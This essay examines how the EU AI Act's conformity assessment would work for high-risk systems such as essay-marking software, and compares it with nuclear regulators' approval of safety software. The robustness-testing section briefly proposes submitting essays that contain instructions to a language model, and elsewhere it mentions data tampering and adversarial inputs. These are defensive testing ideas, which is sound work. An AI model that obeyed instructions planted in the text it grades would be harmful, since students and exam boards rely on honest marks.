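Almada and Petit base their argument on three themes from the study of law and technology. The "pacing problem" is that technology changes faster than law. The "regulatory lens" is the way a law's categories shape what regulators notice, and "institutional path dependence" is the tendency of institutions to keep working as they were built to. All three are plausible risks here. In 2021 the European Commission expected a large set of technical standards within three or four years, but they were still unfinished in 2026. An authority that sees exam software as a product may examine the scoring model closely but give little attention to the exam board's appeals process. An inspector used to checking machinery may not know how to recognise discrimination.

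Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, split the Act's rules for high-risk systems into 87 requirements, which four AI engineers and researchers then classified. Only a minority directly address a source of risk specific to AI, while most require the provider to follow a process or produce a document. Lawyers might have classified the requirements differently, but the finding gives the critics some further support, because it suggests that a provider could put a lot of work into compliance without learning much about how its system treats people.

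The European Commission considered a version of this objection in 2021. One option would have required product-style assessments only for systems that threaten safety. For systems that threaten rights, providers would have had to supply documentation and information, and users would have had to manage more of the risk. The Commission rejected the split because design decisions affect rights as well as safety, and because existing law already bound users but left gaps for providers. This is a good answer for exam software, where the provider's choice of training essays can disadvantage some students before any school uses the product.

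Defenders can also point to the Act's ninth recital, which keeps existing fundamental rights and remedies in force and says that the Act should make them more effective, partly through documentation and record-keeping. The paperwork that Schnitzer and colleagues found could therefore help people enforce their rights, since a student who claims discrimination will need records of how the software worked. Marusvić, in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, adds that EU market law has changed and now serves to build a regulated market that incorporates public interests such as fundamental rights. That helps explain why a market law protects rights, but it doesn't make fairness easier to measure.

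Lawmakers have since moved towards the critics on one point. In 2021 the Commission decided against requiring a separate assessment of the impact on fundamental rights, arguing that data-protection law already required something similar. The final Act requires some deployers, including public exam boards, to carry one out.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk duties, also makes the measurable aspects of fairness easier to test. A provider can't check whether its software disadvantages an ethnic minority or disabled students without knowing who belongs to those groups, and privacy law restricts the use of such data. The Omnibus allows providers of high-risk systems to use it when strictly necessary to find and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must protect the data and delete it once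 they have corrected the bias, if not sooner. Deployers may use such data under similar conditions, so an exam board could run the same check on its own students.

These replies make a good case for measuring what providers can measure before release, but they are less convincing on what happens when an exam board treats a passed test as proof of fairness. A student could still go to court, but would need evidence of a pattern across thousands of scripts. The provider's bias test results would help only if the student or the court could obtain them.

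## How a conformity assessment would be carried out under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, a provider would produce test results for its conformity assessment. For most high-risk systems, including exam software, the provider carries out the whole assessment itself. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the rules as amended in July 2026. The high-risk duties do not start until December 2027, so no provider has yet had to follow them.

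### Purpose and risks

The provider first decides whether its system is high-risk, which depends on the system's intended purpose. The purpose also affects how much the provider has to test, because the requirements apply in light of that purpose under Article 8. A provider selling software for marking short English essays by 16-year-olds needs evidence about such essays only, but it would need evidence about many more kinds of students and tasks if it sold the software for marking student writing in general.

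Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs for the whole life of the product. The provider identifies the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimates them for normal use and foreseeable misuse, and takes measures against them. After release, the provider adds any risks found in its monitoring data. It should reduce risks through design where technically feasible, add controls for those that remain, and give deployers the information and training they need.

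For example, an AI essay marker might score second-language writers too low. The provider could retrain it on more of their essays, send uncertain scripts to human markers, and tell the exam board how accurate the scores are for these students. Any remaining risk must be acceptable, but the Act doesn't give a measure of acceptability, so the provider has to judge. The provider doesn't have to deal with risks that it can't reduce through design or information, such as an exam board employing too few people to handle appeals. It must also consider whether the system could harm people under 18, including many candidates in a school-leaving exam.

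### Tests with thresholds fixed in advance

Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before release, and the provider may also test at any point in development. The tests help the provider choose measures to address the system's risks, and they must also show that the system performs consistently and meets the Act's other requirements. They can include supervised trials on real cases.

The provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. A metric is a quantity that a test measures, such as the share of students whom the software wrongly passes or fails. The Act doesn't define a probabilistic threshold, but the term probably means a limit on how often something may happen. Preferably, the limit would come with a stated level of confidence.

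Suppose a provider decides that at most 2% of pass-or-fail decisions may be wrong, and wants to be 95% sure that the software meets this limit. If it tests the software on 3,000 randomly chosen scripts, the software may get no more than 47 wrong, or about 1.6%. With 55 wrong, the measured rate would still be below 2%, but the software would fail the test, because a system with a true error rate of 2% would get 55 or fewer wrong more than a quarter of the time by chance.

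The provider has to choose the metric in advance because otherwise it could pick whichever one makes the system look best. If human markers give 70% of essays a 3 for structure, software that gives every essay a 3 agrees with them 70% of the time, even though its scores don't depend on what the students wrote. A provider that had already seen this result might be tempted to report only the rate of exact agreement.

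Under the Act, the provider chooses the metrics and thresholds and doesn't have to submit them to anyone before the test. An inspector who wanted to check whether the provider set the thresholds before testing would therefore have to rely mainly on its own dated records.

### The data

Article 10 covers the data used to train, tune and test a system. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must be able to explain where the data came from, how people labelled it, what it is supposed to measure, and what gaps or biases it might contain. If a system doesn't learn from data, these rules apply only to its test data.

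For software that marks essays, the labels are marks given by human examiners, and the provider assumes that they measure writing ability. If the examiners marked a regional dialect harshly, the software would learn to do the same, and a test against the same examiners' marks would show excellent agreement. The provider could only find the problem by having other people re-mark some of the scripts.

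The data must also take account of the place and setting of use, as far as the intended purpose requires. Under Article 42, authorities presume that a system meets this requirement if the provider trained and tested it on data reflecting that setting. A company that trained its software on American essays couldn't rely on the presumption when selling to an Irish exam board.

### The technical file, the logs and the instructions

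Before release, the provider writes the technical documentation that Article 11 requires, and must keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the system's purpose and version, its design, its training data, the risk management system and the plan for monitoring the system after release. The file must describe the testing procedures, data and metrics, explain why the metrics are appropriate, and state how accurate the system is for specific groups of people. It must also contain the test logs and reports, "dated and signed by the responsible persons". Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The provider keeps the file available to authorities for ten years.

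Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so that people can later trace what it did. The logs of an AI essay marker might show which version scored a script, its scores and confidence levels, and whether it sent the script to a person. The provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Exam boards with slow appeals would probably need the logs for longer.

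The deployer receives instructions for use rather than the technical file. Article 13 requires these instructions to state the system's purpose, its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that could make it less accurate. Where appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups. An exam board would learn how accurate the provider found the software to be, but it would have to negotiate for the test reports.

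### Human oversight, accuracy and robustness

Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system while it is in use. They need to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override its output and stop it safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The provider can build these measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. For an essay-marking system, stopping safely could mean that staff can hold back a batch of marks before students see them.

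Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. A robust system copes with errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example by switching to a backup. If a system continues to learn in use, the provider must guard against feedback loops, such as an essay-marking system training on its own incorrect marks. Cybersecurity includes protection against people who tamper with the training data or write inputs designed to make the model fail. The Act sets no numerical levels for accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, but the European Commission must encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods.

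### The quality management system

Article 17 concerns the provider more than the product. The provider needs written procedures for designing and testing systems, managing data, controlling changes, reporting serious incidents and talking to authorities. These procedures must specify which tests staff carry out before, during and after development, and how often. The provider must also state which managers and staff are responsible for what.

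Good procedures make it less likely that someone skips a test or releases the wrong version. But a company can follow its procedures perfectly and still build an AI system that marks essays inaccurately, so evidence about quality management can't replace evidence about the system itself.

### When the provider checks its own system

Annex VI sets out the procedure for a provider that assesses its own system, which the Act calls internal control. It has three steps:

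1. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15.
3. It verifies that the design and development process, and the monitoring after release, are consistent with the documentation.

The provider has finished its testing by this stage, so these steps involve checking the records and not running the system. No outside body sees the file yet, though an authority can demand it later. People disagree about whether a company can be trusted to assess itself, but the procedure at least requires a named person to sign for the result.

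### When a notified body checks it

Under Annex VII, the provider applies to a notified body of its choice and declares that it hasn't made the same application to another one. The provider also submits documentation on its quality management system and on the AI system. The notified body assesses the quality management system and then examines the AI system's technical documentation.

The notified body can have full access to the training, validation and test data where this is relevant and necessary for its task. It may ask the provider for more evidence or further tests. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

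Access to the trained model is more limited. The notified body can inspect the model and its parameters (the numerical values learned in training) only if this is necessary to judge conformity and all other reasonable means have failed. It must give reasons for the request, and EU law on trade secrets and intellectual property still applies. Without this access, the body could still measure accuracy by giving the system new inputs, but it would have more trouble explaining an error or finding a weakness that those inputs did not trigger.

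If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate valid for up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for products. If the system fails, the body must give detailed reasons, and a provider whose training data was the problem must retrain the system before reapplying. The provider must also tell the notified body about changes that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether they require a new assessment. The notified body audits the provider periodically and may run more tests during those audits.

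### Which systems take which route

Article 43 sets the procedure for each kind of system. Only the biometric systems listed in Annex III can require a notified body under the Act's own procedure. These systems identify people remotely, categorise them by their physical or behavioural features, or recognise their emotions.

| System | Procedure | Outside assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Exam marking, hiring, credit scoring, grid safety components and the other Annex III uses apart from biometrics | Annex VI | No |
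| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the EU's own substitute for them | Provider chooses Annex VI or Annex VII | Optional |
| Biometrics in all other cases | Annex VII | Yes |
| AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | The product law's procedure, with the AI requirements added | If the product law requires one |
| AI in products under Section B of Annex I, such as aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery | The product law alone | If the product law requires one |

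If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body in an Annex VII assessment.

The Act's procedure isn't always stricter for more dangerous systems. Under Annex III, a component that can shut down part of an electricity grid needs no outside assessor, while a system that infers museum visitors' emotions may need one. The European Commission can extend outside assessment by notified bodies to the other Annex III uses, but must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

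The European Union rewrote the rules for products in the Omnibus. A manufacturer of a Section A product goes through the assessment that product law already requires, and the AI requirements become part of it. A notified body involved in the assessment has much the same rights to data, further tests and the model as under Annex VII. If a system is both part of such a product and listed in Annex III, the product procedure applies.

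The Omnibus also clarifies that a high-risk AI component does not in itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. They can still do so, but only if they have also applied harmonised standards, or the substitute for them, that cover all of the AI requirements. Most of those standards don't exist yet, so this option currently has little practical value.

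The EU moved machinery to Section B, so the AI Act's requirements no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For products still in Section A, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where product law already gives equal protection, so that the AI Act's duties can be limited there.

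### The declaration, the mark and the register

After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity. Under Annex V, the declaration must identify the system, state that the provider takes sole responsibility, and list any harmonised standards the provider used. If the system processes personal data, the declaration must also state that the system complies with data-protection law. The provider then puts the CE mark on the system, its packaging or its documents.

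Providers must also register Annex III systems in the EU database. The entry includes the declaration of conformity and, for most systems, the instructions for use, but not the test reports. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, so a student should be able to look up the declared accuracy of an AI system that marks exams, and perhaps its accuracy for particular groups.

### An essay marker goes through Annex VI

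Suppose a company wants to sell essay-marking software to an exam board in an EU country. Like New Zealand's, the software gives each text four scores between 0 and 4 and sends doubtful scripts to human markers. An exam board that built the software for its own use would be the provider and have to take the same steps. The Act doesn't prescribe specific tests for essay marking, but a file that met its requirements would probably look something like this.

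**Test data.** The provider would collect several thousand scripts that its developers had never used. Two examiners would mark each script without seeing the software's scores or each other's, and a senior examiner would settle disagreements. Some essay topics should be missing from the training data, because the exam board will set new topics every year. The provider would need a random sample to estimate overall accuracy. It could add scripts near the pass mark or from small groups, but would have to report these separately because including them would skew the overall figure.

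**Metrics.** The most important one is the share of students whom the software wrongly passes or fails, with wrong passes and wrong fails counted separately. The provider would also need:

- exact agreement with the examiners on each of the four scores, and agreement within one point
- a measure such as weighted kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and penalises large errors more than small ones
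- the average difference between software and human scores, which shows whether the software is too harsh or too generous
- the agreement between the two examiners, as a standard of comparison
- the correlation between the four scores, which shows whether the software is really measuring four different things

The last of these would have revealed the weakness Dong and Darr found in New Zealand's software, where three supposedly separate scores were nearly the same.

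The provider would compare wrong fails and average differences by first language, disability, sex and type of school. A random sample of 3,000 scripts would contain only about 150 from a group that makes up 5% of students, which is too few to detect a modest difference, so the provider would have to collect extra scripts from small groups. To check for differences by disability or ethnicity, it could use sensitive personal data under the conditions that the Omnibus sets.

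**Robustness tests.** Changing the line breaks in an essay should not change its scores. Adding ten spelling mistakes should lower its accuracy score but not its content score, and repeating a paragraph should not raise any score. Testers should submit blank, copied and off-topic scripts, as well as essays that contain instructions to a language model, to see whether the software catches them. They should also interrupt the software halfway through a batch, because a technical fault can produce wrong marks even when the model works correctly, as happened in Massachusetts.

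To test human oversight, the provider could plant wrong scores among the scripts that people review and count how many the reviewers correct. This would show whether they are exercising judgement or mostly accepting the scores they see.

**Records.** The file would contain the thresholds and the date the company set them, a description of the test scripts and how the examiners marked them, signed reports for each test, and the exact version tested. If the company relied on another firm's language model, for example to screen for off-topic scripts, it would need to record that model's version too.

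The three steps of Annex VI come last. Someone at the company verifies that the quality procedures meet Article 17, compares the test results with the thresholds, and confirms that the version for sale is the one described in the file. If the software misses a threshold, the company can improve it and test it again on fresh scripts. It could also narrow the intended purpose, for instance by excluding a type of essay that the software marks badly. It shouldn't lower the threshold, because the threshold would then no longer have been fixed in advance.

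### Turning the legal text into 66 checks

In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) tried to translate the Act into a common list of checks, which would spare providers from working all this out alone. They grouped the Act's duties for high-risk systems under 11 requirements, such as technical robustness, fairness and record-keeping, and divided these into 48 parts. They drew on international standards, an auditing manual, data-protection law and research papers to find 66 ways of verifying them.

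Each activity is either a control or a test. Controls check procedures, documents and safeguards, such as a person's ability to override the system. Tests examine how the system or its data behaves, for example under heavy load or deliberate attack. Buscemi and colleagues also label each activity by whether it examines the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the finished product.

Of the 66 activities, 53 are controls and only 13 are tests, one of which is a check for encryption. When Schnitzer and colleagues classified the Act's requirements, they similarly found that most concern processes and documents. The only activity under "accuracy and uncertainty" checks calibration, meaning whether the system's confidence matches how often it is right. An essay-marking system could be well calibrated and still be wrong too often. Under technical documentation, the provider has to compile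 evidence of performance more generally, but the mapping specifies no metrics or thresholds for particular uses.

The list also goes beyond the Act in places. For instance, its check for an independent ethics committee or officer comes from a UNESCO recommendation and has no counterpart in Articles 8 to 17. Buscemi and colleagues don't present the list as exhaustive or binding, and it is probably more useful for organising evidence than for interpreting the law.

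A case study applied the mapping to software that the truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Developers had tested the software under heavy simulated traffic and with artificial attacks, and uncertain detections went to a person. But the case study reports no detection rates, and several of its entries describe what the project should do rather than what it did. It shows that a project can sort its evidence under the 11 requirements, but not that two assessors using the list would reach the same verdict.

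The Scania system may not need the Act's procedure, because road vehicles come under Section B of Annex I and vehicle law would govern its assessment.

### A trial self-certification

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) assessed a working system that recognises emotions from faces. The system is based on the software behind RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. They used a catalogue of questions from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, which covers six aspects of trustworthy AI, and assessed two of them, reliability and fairness.

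The original software was no longer under development, so they rebuilt it. The rebuilt version chose the right one of four emotions in about 54% of cases, which might have seemed acceptable. However, its confidence in its answers averaged only about 27%, barely above the 25% of a random guess. The image collections also had no information on people's age, sex or race, so nobody could have checked whether the software performed equally well across those groups.

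Autischer and colleagues built a larger model and added images, including some that simulated poor lighting and head coverings. They used other software to estimate each person's age, sex and race. The new version reached 68% accuracy, above their minimum of 60%, and its average confidence rose to 79%. They concluded that it met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

The results are less reassuring in detail:

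| Group or condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All test images | 68.2% |
| Female faces | 69.8% |
| Male faces | 66.2% |
| White people | nearly 70% |
| Asian people | 67% |
| Black people | 62% |
| People aged 70 or over | 45.6% |
| Blurred images | 54.9% |

They called the gap of about eight percentage points between racial groups acceptable, but set no limit for it. Accuracy for people over 70 was well below the 60% minimum. They left this as a known limitation because they couldn't find more training images and older people were not the installation's main audience. That may be reasonable for an artwork, but it shows how much a verdict can depend on how a provider describes its intended users.

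The rise in confidence is also not clearly an improvement. A system that is 79% confident on average but right only 68% of the time is overconfident, which the calibration check in Buscemi and colleagues' list should detect. The gain in accuracy is hard to interpret because the new version was given a different mix of images from the old one.

The trial gives good evidence that testing can find faults that documentation does not reveal, since the original accuracy figures did not show the low confidence or the missing demographic data. But it could not establish that the system complies with the AI Act. Autischer and colleagues note that the harmonised standards were unfinished and that the Fraunhofer catalogue is not one of them. They had also assessed their own system, left out four of the catalogue's six aspects, and not set up the quality management and monitoring the Act requires. Even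 a complete self-assessment would not have been enough, because emotion recognition counts as biometrics and must be assessed by a notified body unless the provider has applied harmonised standards.

### Most of the standards are still missing

Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards through a joint committee on AI. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each published standard to see whether it accurately reflects the Act. If it does, the Commission has the standard cited in the EU's Official Journal. The standard creates a presumption of conformity only after this citation.

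The standards were originally due in 2025. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). One measure was to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission stressed how urgent the standards were at a committee meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025.

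The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers quality management systems for providers of AI systems in any sector. The Commission has since cited it, and it has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. As of early December, it appears to be the only one of the Act's standards to have reached that stage, and less than four weeks of the target quarter remain.

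A provider can now get a presumption of conformity for its company procedures under Article 17, but apparently not for its system's accuracy, its data quality or its risk management. An essay-marking company can still assess its own system under Annex VI without standards, but it has to justify its choice of metrics and thresholds, and an authority may later disagree. The gap matters more for biometric systems, because their providers can't choose self-assessment until standards cover the requirements.

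If the standards remain late, the Commission can write substitutes, called common specifications, which also give a presumption of conformity. It may do this only if no suitable standard has been cited and none is likely to be cited within a reasonable time. A provider that doesn't follow a common specification has to show that its own solution is at least as good.

### When the duties start

The European Union originally planned to apply the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and from 2 August 2027 for products, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Besides the unfinished standards and national authorities, the EU cited delays in common specifications, other guidance and member states' arrangements for conformity assessment. It believed that keeping the original schedule would have raised the cost of compliance too much.

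The new dates are fixed. The Commission is supposed to have the necessary guidance and standards in place by then, but providers will have to comply even if it doesn't. An essay-marking company now has just under a year to prepare, and it may have to collect and mark its test scripts before it knows what the standards on accuracy and data will require.

Public authorities' existing systems have a later deadline of 2 August 2030. If a state exam board introduced essay-marking software in November 2027, students could therefore sit three summers of exams before anyone had to complete a conformity assessment of the software.

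## The case for leaving testing to sector regulators, as nuclear safety does

People who would leave testing to sector regulators want more AI systems to go through something like the nuclear process, in which the regulator knows the plant, judges the software as part of it and can refuse permission. A nuclear operator that installs new protection software cannot rely on it until the regulator accepts the evidence that it is safe, whereas a company that sells essay-marking software in the EU will not need anyone else's agreement before release.

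A regulator who knows the plant can set a meaningful reliability target for its software. Suppose a reactor has a fault that requires an emergency shutdown about once in ten years, and its protection software fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. The software would then miss a needed shutdown about once in 10,000 years. Whether that is tolerable depends on how bad the fault is and whether the plant has another way to shut down. The regulator can start from a tolerable risk and work back to a target for the software. Legislators writing one law for all high-risk AI can't do this, which helps explain why the AI Act requires appropriate accuracy without giving numbers.

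Judging the whole plant also lets a regulator accept mediocre software with a strong backup, or reject good software because the operators would have too little time to take over if it failed. A conformity assessment under the AI Act mainly covers the product, not how an exam board using it staffs its appeals.

A nuclear regulator can refuse permission, so the operator has to prove that software is safe before using it. Under the AI Act, by contrast, an authority usually has to find something wrong with a product already on sale before it can act. The EU leaves reactor protection to nuclear law, which is already demanding, so a general AI law would be worth extending to reactors only if it improved on that system.

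### How nuclear regulators approve software

Engineers begin by sorting a plant's functions according to their importance for safety. Under the international standard IEC 61226, category A contains the functions with the main role in keeping the plant safe, such as tripping the reactor. Category B functions support those in category A, and category C functions contribute less directly. The category determines how strictly the developers must work and which other standards apply. The main ones appear in a list that CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC published with their joint paper:

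| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| IEC 61226 | Sorting functions into categories and systems into classes |
| IEC 61513 | General requirements for control systems important to safety |
| IEC 60880 | Software for category A functions |
| IEC 62138 | Software for category B and C functions |
| IEC 60987 | Hardware for computer-based systems |

IEC 61513 is the nuclear version of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics.

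Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects two kinds of evidence about important software. "Production excellence" means that the developers worked to a high standard at every stage, from specification to finished system. "Independent confidence-building measures" are checks by people outside the development team on whether the finished system is fit for its job. EDF Energy (2024), which operates Britain's nuclear power stations, describes both in slides on software assurance. It assesses the manufacturer's processes against IEC 61508, and then it or its agent chooses further checks to suit the application. These can include analysing the code without running it, black-box testing, reviewing the tools the developers used, and looking at how the product has performed elsewhere.

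Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in the other. An outsider's test may reveal that a careful team misunderstood what the plant needs, and careful development can keep out a rare fault that tests might miss.

The supplier first tests the equipment in the factory, where engineers can simulate a dangerous fault without harming anyone. Engineers run commissioning tests once it is in the plant, because a sensor, cable or setting there may differ from the one in the factory. Staff later run regular proof tests to find hidden failures.

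These checks can still miss faults, so plants have backups that work differently from the main system. Copies of the same software would share its flaws, and even a second program written by another team helps less than it might seem to. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of an official British study group, warned against assuming that two different programs fail independently. If each fails once in 1,000 demands, it doesn't follow that both will fail together only once in a million.

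The operator brings the evidence together in a safety case, a written argument that the plant is safe enough. In Britain the operator must show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", which means it has taken every safety measure except those whose cost is grossly disproportionate to their benefit. The regulator's specialists look for weak points in the argument and can ask for more evidence.

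Littlewood and colleagues found that following the standards of the time was not enough to establish that a system was fit for its purpose. The AI Act relies on standards much more, through its presumption of conformity.

In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Cantero, Poletto Antonacci and colleagues distinguish rules that prescribe how to do something from rules that limit the risk and leave the method to the designer. Britain mostly uses the second kind for nuclear plants, though not every country does. Its nuclear regulator, ONR, argues in *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) that this approach suits AI better because detailed rules and standards take time to mature. The drawback is that companies are less certain what evidence the regulator will accept.

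### Sizewell B's protection software

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on England's east coast, began operating in 1995 with a computer-based protection system. According to a minister's description in Hansard (1989), the official record of the British parliament, this primary system would protect against all faults, while a secondary system without computers would protect only against the more likely ones. So the plant could not count on the secondary system if the software failed during one of the rarest faults.

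Both systems have four channels and act when at least two of them signal a need for action, so one broken channel can't prevent or cause a shutdown by itself.

The nuclear inspectorate, a forerunner of ONR, would not consent to Nuclear Electric operating the primary system's software until the company had made an acceptable safety case, according to a 1991 ministerial answer (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). The inspectorate also published its safety requirements for the software, so outsiders could see what the company had to show.

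Westinghouse supplied the software, and Nuclear Electric commissioned extensive reviews and analysis of it. The project also tested the equipment while it was running. In *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, Tooley and Stokes (1992) described plans to connect a representative set of the equipment to a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates. A harness of this kind feeds simulated signals to a system and records its responses.

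The operator claimed that the primary system would fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, report that engineers ran 5,000 simulated demands to support this claim, slightly more than the 4,600 failure-free tests needed for 99% confidence in that rate. When engineers replaced the data processing and control system at Dungeness B, another British station, they used similar tests to support a claim of one failure in 100 demands for its more important parts.

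Reactor protection suits this method unusually well. Each test simulates a plant fault through readings such as temperature, pressure and neutron flux, and the right response is always to trip the reactor, so nobody has to judge each result. The system resets after a trip, which stops one test from influencing the next. If the software fails a test, the developers have to correct it and restart the whole series. The main difficulty is choosing the faults, because the mix has to match what the plant will meet in operation.

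It is hard to show that software does much better than one failure in 1,000 demands, a rate that may sound lax for a reactor. Littlewood and colleagues, who studied this soon after Sizewell B opened, called the reliability levels that can be demonstrated for software "quite modest" and advised against safety cases that need more. They also found that it had often been difficult and expensive to show during licensing that software would be dependable enough. A later research report for ONR concluded that no single method could estimate software reliability accurately, which is a good reason to combine several kinds of evidence.

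Sizewell B shows that a regulator can require evidence about software before giving its consent. It gives less reason to think that the process finds every important fault. Littlewood and colleagues noted that safety-critical computer systems had a good record, but far too little operating experience to show that any of them was free from dangerous design faults.

### Where learned software breaks these methods

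The Sizewell B software followed rules that people had written. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a study by the consultancy Adelard, examined what would change if software learned its behaviour from data. It found that ONR's general safety principles were sound but that the detailed guidance would need to be reinterpreted. People can't easily follow how machine-learning systems reach their outputs, methods for validating the systems were still under development, and good standards were scarce. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), an update for ONR, describes much the same problems.

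The most basic difficulty in verifying an AI system may be the lack of a complete specification. Engineers usually verify software against a document that gives the correct output for every input. Adelard points out that if engineers could write such a document for an AI system's task, they could probably do the task without AI. In practice, the training data act as the specification, but an inspector can't read 10,000 labelled images and work out what the system should do with the next one.

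Opaque reasoning makes errors harder to fix. In conventional software, an engineer can often trace a wrong output to a particular instruction and correct it. Developers of a learned system have to change the data or the training method and retrain it, which may alter its behaviour on inputs it used to handle correctly.

Tests are also less informative for a learned system than for one with written rules. If a rule shuts down the reactor above 300 degrees, engineers can test it at 299, 300 and 301 and be fairly confident about 250 and 350, because they can read the rule. A learned system might work at all five temperatures and fail at 320. The 2021 study for ONR illustrates this with a picture of a thoroughly tested system that still has two undetected defects between the test cases.

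Nuclear plants produce plenty of data about normal operation but very little about accidents, so an AI system trained only on plant records would have little training on accidents, where its performance matters most. Developers can add simulated accidents to the training data, but every simulation leaves something out, and it is hard to predict how the system will respond when a real accident differs from the simulated ones.

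These problems weaken both kinds of evidence that ONR expects. Production excellence is hard to show when AI methods change so quickly that there is no agreed good practice. Adelard expects testers will often have to treat the trained model as a black box during the independent checks. It concludes that, for all but the simplest applications, an AI component can't currently achieve the same reliability as conventional software. Elsewhere, its report makes the more cautious claim that nobody can show that an AI component is as reliable. The cautious claim is easier to defend, since a system may be very reliable even if nobody can prove it.

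CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC took a similar view in 2024, writing that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. That claim seems too strong for a system used only to trigger a reactor's emergency shutdown. Its inputs would be numbers from sensors, and the correct response to a simulated emergency would be known, so engineers could run the same 5,000 tests as for Sizewell B. If it passed them all, they would have an upper limit on its failure rate, at least for faults like those they simulated. They would still have much less other evidence than for conventional software, because nobody could check the system's reasoning against a specification. They would also need separate tests to measure how often it shut down a healthy reactor.

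### Making the plant safe even if the AI fails

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC advise operators to rely less on the AI and more on the equipment around it. They recommend the simplest technology that will do the job, which may mean not using AI. If operators do use AI, conventional equipment can limit its outputs to a range that is safe even if the AI is wrong. For example, an AI system that adjusts a pump might be able to change the speed only within a range that engineers have shown to be safe.

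The regulators also explain what to do where no AI standard exists, using the example of an AI assistant for control-room staff. The operator would start from the existing standards for control rooms and safety software, identify where they don't fit the AI, and add safeguards to cover those gaps. The regulators did not expect AI standards specific to nuclear power in the near future. Their paper sets no requirements and isn't official guidance. If one of the three regulators accepts a use of AI, the other two may still refuse it.

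An AI trip function could also work alongside the existing protection system. The conventional system could still catch faults the AI missed, and the plant would gain time if the AI detected a fault earlier. But Adelard notes that extra false alarms could cancel out this benefit.

### Trials in Britain and abroad

ONR has explored specific uses of AI in a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies discuss how they could justify a new technology before anyone applies to use it. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* covered a pilot, whose report found little established good practice for regulating AI. A second project ran from September 2025 to March 2026 and considered three applications in more detail:

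| Application | What the AI would do | Performance | Other checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray images of welds | Clear each image or flag a serious defect | Target: find 90% of serious defects, with 95% confidence | A specialist reviews the flagged images and a sample of the rest |
| Radioactive sludge | Estimate from video of falling drops how runny the sludge is | Target: at least two drops in three correct | Staff decide how far to fill the container |
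| Sorting radioactive waste | Recognise particular items | About 80% at present | A separate detector measures gamma radiation |

ONR found no fundamental reason why these uses would be incompatible with existing regulation, but said that meeting safety and environmental requirements would depend on the detailed design. The findings are not a formal regulatory position, and a separate team would assess any real application. The project consisted of workshops and drafts of safety arguments, so it is better evidence of what ONR might be willing to consider than of how well the software works.

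The participants structured each draft around three claims: the requirements were clear enough, the system met them at the start, and it would go on meeting them. They found that an operator buying AI would need enough expertise of its own to judge the product, because the operator can't pass its legal responsibility to the supplier. Training data for weld inspection could also be scarce, because good manufacturing leaves few defects to learn from.

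The weld system shows why a regulator needs to know how people will use the software. At exactly 90% detection, it would miss one serious defect in ten, and most of these would go unnoticed because the specialist checks only a sample of the cleared images. That might be acceptable, since 90% is already the industry standard and the plant has other protection against leaks. But the developers had trained and tested the software only on images with defects, so their test couldn't measure how often it would flag a sound weld, which largely determines how much work it would save.

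The waste sorter has a harder standard to meet because, according to ONR, the existing manual process puts no items in the wrong category. The developers want the sorter to match this and work faster, so they would have to rely heavily on the gamma detector to catch the AI's errors.

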